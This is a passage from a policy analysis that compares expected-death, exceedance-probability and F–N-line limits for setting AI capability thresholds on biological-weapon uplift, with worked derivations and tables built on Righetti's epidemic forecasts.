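|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2,000 | 8,000 |
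| With AI, before safeguards | 14,000 | 58,000 |
| Added by AI | 12,000 | 50,000 |

Given the same evidence, a regulator with a limit of 20,000 expected deaths per year would approve this scenario if it used the medians and reject it if it used the averages.

Using medians also gives up the main practical advantage of expected deaths, which is that they can be added together. Suppose two AI models each have an independent 40% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes 100,000 expected deaths per year and a safe one causes none. The median for each model is zero, but the median for the two together is 100,000, because there is a 64% chance that at least one is dangerous. The averages are 40,000 for each model and 80,000 for the two together.

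A median is also unaffected by how bad the worst cases are. If the highest tenth of Righetti's simulated results were a hundred times worse, his headline figure would still be 14,000. People who prefer expected deaths usually do so because the measure counts the whole of a possible catastrophe, and a median of this kind leaves most of it out. Righetti does publish the ranges, so anyone can make the correction.

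### Exceedance probabilities beyond the record

Exceedance probabilities are still unreliable for the very largest events. The power law and the log-normal curve were fitted to the same 72 epidemics, but their estimates already differ by more than half for the chance of a billion deaths. In a conference abstract from April 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated a recurrence time of less than 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most of humanity, assuming that a vaccine or treatment took a year. No such pandemic has happened, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

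The published margins of error don't include this kind of uncertainty. The original interval for a pandemic on the scale of 1918 was 332 to 489 years, and the corrected estimate of about 880 years is well outside it.

Someone who favours expected deaths can fairly say that both measures suffer from the same lack of data when a regulator limits the probability of exceeding a billion deaths, or sets a series of limits that reaches that high. At 100,000 or a million deaths, however, the record contains enough events to show when an estimate is bad. An average always includes the unobserved part of the curve, while a regulator who limits an exceedance probability can choose a casualty level within the observed part, although that limit then ignores anything larger.

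This advantage is smaller for deliberate epidemics, because Righetti finds that none has occurred, so forecasters have no past events to count at any death toll. In his scenario with AI, the high end of the range for the chance of an epidemic is still 85 times the low end, compared with about 250 times for deaths per year.

### Are natural epidemics a fair guide?

Righetti thinks the death tolls of natural epidemics are a good proxy for how many people a deliberate one would kill. The proxy can only cover severity, because how often new diseases emerge from animals has no bearing on how often people attempt attacks. Righetti estimates the frequency of attacks separately.

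Even severity could differ in either direction. Attackers might choose whatever is easiest to make, which needn't be what is most deadly. But they would be trying to cause harm, so fewer of their epidemics should be very mild. Righetti treats these as opposing effects, without evidence on which is stronger.

The forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical record implies. He suggests that a pathogen that deadly may be very hard to design. If the forecasters are right, the tail for deliberate epidemics is thinner than for natural ones, and the average is lower and easier to estimate. But they were judging something nobody has observed, and Righetti treats the survey as a check on the literature, not as independent evidence.

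Most of the epidemics in the historical record also came before antibiotics and modern vaccines, which would reduce the toll today. The toll depends on people's response too. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that in some countries Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people if nobody had tried to slow its spread. A factor of eight is larger than the disagreement between most of the averages above, and a government's preparations could change it.

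AI could change severity too. Righetti uses the same death toll with and without AI, but suggests that future work allow for more sophisticated attackers causing deadlier epidemics. In another scenario, AI also helps people identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic, and his median rises to 50,000 deaths per year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. If AI made the worst epidemics more likely relative to the others, the tail index would fall, and a tail fitted to four centuries of natural disease would understate the average.

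## A worked derivation of the capability limit under each measure

Running the same backward derivation under each measure is one way to compare them. The limits in this example are illustrative, and no company or regulator has adopted them.

In this example, capability x is the number of percentage points that an AI model adds to the share of science graduates who can complete a dangerous laboratory task. Righetti puts that share at 1% without AI, so a model with x = 5 would raise it to 6%. He counts 20 million science graduates, so each percentage point adds 200,000 people who can complete the task.

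*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive thresholds from expected harm for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support a number. Its model multiplies the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm if it does. There are data on all three for cybercrime but practically none for sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can correct a bad biological estimate by checking it against events. That is a good reason not to use any of the values of x below as policy. The ratios between these values are more reliable, because most of the ratios don't depend on how often people attempt attacks.

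### How x turns into deaths

In Righetti's main AI scenario, x is 10 and the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Spreading that increase evenly gives 0.09% per point.

This is a simplification, because the scenario also makes biology PhDs more capable and graduates more willing to try. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, multiplying his inputs would give about 0.03% per point, and every limit on x would be three times as high. His own uncertainty is much larger. At the top of his ranges, each point adds about 13 times as much risk as in the central case, and at the bottom about a seventh as much. But such an error changes all the limits by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between measures.

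The example draws each epidemic's death toll from a power law that starts at 10,000 deaths and has a tail index of 0.7, close to the value for historical epidemics. Any death toll above 100 million counts as 100 million. About one epidemic in five kills more than 100,000 people, one in 25 kills more than a million, and one in 631 reaches the cap. The average is 505,000 deaths, and the epidemics at the cap account for 31% of it.

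Together these give the F–N curve for the risk that the model adds. For N between 10,000 and 100 million,

F(N) = 0.0009x × (10,000/N)^0.7

### Four limits on x

The first limit allows 1,000 added expected deaths per year. The second allows an added 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The other two are criterion lines through the point N = 100,000, F = 0.001: F = 100/N, with a slope of 1, and F = 10,000,000/N², with a slope of 2.

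All four apply to the increase in risk that the model causes. If they applied to the total risk, it would exceed both lines before anyone released a model. Without AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic at the cap is already about 2.4 in a million, which is more than the 1 in a million that the slope-1 line allows.

**Expected deaths.** Each point of x adds 0.0009 × 505,000, or about 454 deaths per year. Dividing 1,000 by 454 gives a limit of 2.2 points.

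**Exceedance probability.** Each point adds 0.0009 × 0.2, or 0.018%, to the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths. The limit of 0.1% allows 5.6 points.

With a **slope of 1**, the line falls faster than the curve, so the curve is highest relative to the line at the largest death toll, 100 million. There the line allows a probability of 1 in a million per year, and each point of x adds 1.4 in a million, so the limit on x is 0.7 points.

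**Slope of 2.** At 100 million deaths, this line allows a chance of only 1 in a billion, so the limit is a thousand times lower, at 0.0007 points.

The table's last column gives roughly how large a trial a company would need to find out whether its model was over the limit. The figures are for a trial with one group using the model and one without it, a 1% success rate in the group without it, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

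| Measure | Largest permitted x | Extra graduates able to do the task | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths per year | 2.2 points | 440,000 | 660 |
| 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths | 5.6 points | 1.1 million | 180 |
| Slope of 1 | 0.7 points | 140,000 | 4,300 |
| Slope of 2 | 0.0007 points | 140 | 3 billion |

A company could run the first two trials, although both are larger than the Active Site experiment, which had 153 participants in total. The third would be very expensive. The fourth would need far more science graduates than the 20 million in the model, so a company with a slope-2 limit could never show that its AI model was below the threshold, and in practice the limit would forbid any help that a test could detect.

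Expected deaths looks like the stricter measure in the first two rows only because of the limits chosen. A model with an x of 5.6 adds about 2,500 expected deaths per year, so a regulator who allowed 2,500 instead of 1,000 would get the same threshold as under the exceedance limit. The two limits are in different units, and there is no neutral way to match them. Anterola and colleagues similarly warn that their cyber estimates are yearly totals, while California's $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident.

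The exceedance limit and the two lines are easier to compare because all three allow the same chance of 100,000 deaths. They differ only in how they treat other death tolls.

### The factor between a line and a single limit

Those differences follow a simple formula. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly probability p of an event with at least n deaths, and draws a line with slope a through that point, called the line's *anchor*. Let k be the increase in the chance of an epidemic per point of x, s the size of the smallest epidemic, M the cap and α the tail index.

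1. Under the single limit, kx(s/n)^α can be at most p. The largest permitted x is therefore (p/k) × (n/s)^α.
2. At the cap, the line allows a probability of p(n/M)^a, and the curve's height there is kx(s/M)^α. If a is greater than α, this is where the line is strictest, so the largest permitted x is (p/k) × (n/M)^a × (M/s)^α.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives (M/n)^(a−α).

In the example, M/n is 1,000, so a slope of 1 makes the limit about 8 times stricter (1,000^0.3) and a slope of 2 makes it about 7,900 times stricter (1,000^1.3).

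The ratio between the two limits doesn't depend on the tolerated probability, the number of attacks or the size of the smallest epidemic. Even if forecasters disagreed by a factor of a hundred about how many people would attempt an attack, the slope-2 line would still be 7,900 times stricter than the single limit.

The formula also shows why a supposedly risk-neutral line is so much stricter than a single exceedance limit. A line is stricter only if it is steeper than the hazard's own curve. With a tail index of 0.7, a slope of 1 is steeper by 0.3, and the difference compounds over the thousandfold gap between the anchor and the cap. A line with a slope of 0.7 would run parallel to the curve and give the same result as the single limit.

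The choice of measure matters more than the quality of the risk estimate when the F–N line has a slope of 2, but can matter less when the slope is 1. Righetti's range for the added chance of an epidemic spans a factor of almost 90. Switching between the exceedance limit and the slope-1 line moves the threshold by a factor of 8, so better evidence about attackers could easily move it further. Switching to the slope-2 line moves it by a factor of 7,900, far more than the range in Righetti's estimate.

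### Moving the cap and the anchor

Whoever chooses the cap has little evidence to base it on. Raising it from 100 million deaths to eight billion changes the permitted x as follows.

| Measure | Cap of 100 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths per year | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Slope of 1 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Slope of 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0000024 |

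The expected-deaths and slope-1 limits both become about four times stricter, so they are almost equally sensitive to the cap. People who prefer a criterion line because nobody can estimate an average death toll don't gain much from a slope of 1, since they still have to decide how large the worst epidemic could be. The slope-2 limit becomes 300 times stricter and now allows less than one extra graduate.

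The exceedance limit doesn't change. If the higher cap is right, a model with an x of 5.6 would still pass, even though it would add about 9,700 expected deaths per year instead of 2,500.

The anchor matters as much as the cap. In the next table, the cap is again 100 million, and each regulator chooses a different point on the same slope-1 line and uses it either as a single limit or as the anchor for a line.

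| Tolerated yearly chance | Single limit | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 10,000 deaths | 11 | 0.7 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1% of 100,000 deaths | 5.6 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% of 1 million deaths | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 0.001% of 10 million deaths | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001% of 100 million deaths | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The three measures agree if the anchor is at the cap, so the extreme strictness of the slope-2 line comes from fixing it at a fairly small disaster and extending it to a huge one. But a regulator can't solve this by anchoring the line at 100 million deaths, because the line rises steeply toward smaller disasters and would then allow a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people.

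Regulators could also keep the tolerated probability at 0.1% but apply it to a larger disaster. Moving the threshold from 100,000 deaths to a million would raise the single limit to 28 points, the slope-1 limit to 7 and the slope-2 limit to 0.07. Someone who thinks of 0.1% as the cautious part of the rule may not notice how much the limits depend on the death threshold.

Setting a minimum probability below which the line cannot fall makes the slope-2 limit usable. If the minimum is 1 in 100,000 per year, which the line reaches at a million deaths, the slope-2 limit rises from 0.0007 to 0.28 points and the slope-1 limit from 0.7 to 1.4. Neither limit then depends on whether the cap is 100 million or eight billion. Both depend instead on the minimum the regulator chooses, and a minimum ten times lower would reduce the slope-2 limit to 0.06.

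### If large epidemics are much rarer

This derivation assumes a fat tail. A regulator who agreed with forecasters who think very deadly engineered epidemics are unlikely might use a higher tail index. With an index of 2.5, only one epidemic in 316 would kill more than 100,000 people, and the average would be about 17,000 deaths.

| Measure | Tail index 0.7 | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
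| 1,000 expected deaths per year | 2.2 | 37 | 67 |
| 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths | 5.6 | 35 | No limit |
| Slope of 1 | 0.7 | 11 | 11 |
| Slope of 2 | 0.0007 | 1.1 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the model would pass even if every science graduate could do the task with its help.

The slope-1 line becomes the stricter of the two when the tail index passes 1.75. At an index of 2.5, the hazard's curve falls faster than either line, so it comes closest to them at the smallest epidemic, with 10,000 deaths. There the slope-1 line allows a yearly chance of 1%, which x reaches at 11 points. The slope-2 line allows 10%, because it is steeper and passes through the same anchor at 100,000 deaths. The general formula still works if s replaces M.

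TU Delft describes a slope of 2 as risk-averse. This steeper line is stricter than the shallower one for death tolls above the anchor, but more lenient below it. A regulator who chose the steeper line as a precaution, without knowing the tail index, might end up with no limit on the model.

Cybercrime may do most of its harm through many small incidents. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm per year. They attribute about 73% of that to phishing, business email fraud and common malware, in incidents each far too small to count as a catastrophe. They say this split is a modelling choice rather than a finding. If the split is roughly right, a limit on the probability of a billion-dollar incident would leave out most of the harm, while a limit on expected losses would include it.

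They also take the capability as given and ask how effective safeguards would have to be, rather than asking how capable a model may be. To keep the added harm below $1 billion per year, safeguards would have to cut the exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of what it is under public access. The same can be done with x. A model with an x of 10 would need safeguards that removed 78% of its added risk to meet the limit on expected deaths, 44% for the exceedance limit, 93% for the slope-1 line and 99.993% for the slope-2 line.

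### A capability that makes epidemics deadlier

The choice of measure also affects which abilities a company should worry about. In Righetti's second scenario, AI or another tool also helps with what he calls virus discovery. The test is whether an expert team can produce a design that most members of a national security panel think could cause a major pandemic.

In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack stays the same, but the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

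| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 14,000 |
| The same, plus virus discovery | 1.3% | 52,000 |

Help with laboratory work and planning accounts for 78% of the total increase in the chance of an epidemic but 24% of the total increase in expected deaths, with virus discovery accounting for the other 76%. A regulator who tolerated a 1.5% chance of an epidemic would approve both AI scenarios, while one who tolerated 20,000 expected deaths would approve only the first.

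The subject experts who reviewed Righetti's model saw an even bigger difference. Adding virus discovery raised their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic from 0.6% to 0.8%, but raised their median estimate of expected deaths from 7,000 to 68,000.

These shares depend partly on the order of the scenarios. Virus discovery comes last, when nearly a million people can already use a dangerous design. On its own, virus discovery would probably add much less, because few people could use such a design.

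An exceedance limit can reflect the change if its casualty level is high enough. Assuming Righetti's ranges for deaths are log-normal, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10 million people rises roughly sevenfold, from about 0.05% to 0.4%. The chance of one that kills more than 10,000 rises by only a quarter. So a company would have a strong reason to restrict virus discovery if it limited the probability of a very large epidemic, but little reason if it limited the probability of a fairly small one.

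The right threshold for x therefore depends on the model's other capabilities. Suppose a model's ability to discover viruses made large epidemics more common, lowering the tail index from 0.7 to 0.5. The permitted x would fall from 5.6 to 3.5 points under the exceedance limit, from 2.2 to 0.6 under expected deaths, and from 0.7 to 0.11 under the slope-1 line. A company that limits expected deaths would need a threshold for laboratory help about four times stricter for models that can discover viruses than for models that can't.

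### Extending the Dutch and British lines

A regulator might borrow an anchor from industrial safety rather than invent one. At one million deaths, the Dutch line allows a probability of 10^-15 per year, and the slope-1 line through HSE's criterion of 50 deaths allows 10^-8. In the example, each point of x adds about 1 in 28,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic of that size.

With the cap at 100 million deaths, the British line would permit an x of 0.00007 points, or 14 extra graduates worldwide. The Dutch line would permit about a hundred-millionth of a graduate. The British criterion would permit 0.22 points if it were used as a single limit, with no line drawn through it, but every epidemic would then count only as an event with 50 or more deaths, however many people it killed.

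The lines give such extreme results partly because they apply to the wrong unit. The Dutch line applies to each of about 1,000 sites separately, and an AI model that people use everywhere isn't comparable to one site.

For a single nationwide activity, the flood committee's formula gives a line of 1/N² instead of 0.001/N². The world has about 470 times as many people as the Netherlands, and if the tolerated deaths rise in proportion, the constant rises by the square of 470, to about 220,000. The resulting line is 220 million times more lenient than the original, but it still permits an x of only 0.000016 points, or three graduates. Correcting the unit therefore doesn't fix the Dutch line, because the main problem is a slope of 2 extended across so many orders of magnitude.

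The British line is not based on such a formula. HSE seems to have stopped at 1,000 deaths when it converted the line to expected deaths, and extending the line to 100 million deaths takes it to 100,000 times that number.

Geography is another obstacle. Koessler and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators limit the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Frontier AI companies offer their services globally, so a limit on AI risk may need to cover harm anywhere. Natural epidemics would also far exceed both lines even if AI had never existed.

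Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, allows accidents with 10 × N deaths at a frequency of 0.00001/N², which is the industrial line written in another form. But in the survey they cite, the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. If an AI regulator drew a slope-1 line through one of those points, the permitted x would vary by a factor of up to 100,000 depending on which industry it copied.

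The alternative is to derive the anchor from the costs and benefits of AI itself. Shipping regulators have done something similar, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They calculated aviation's revenue per death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.
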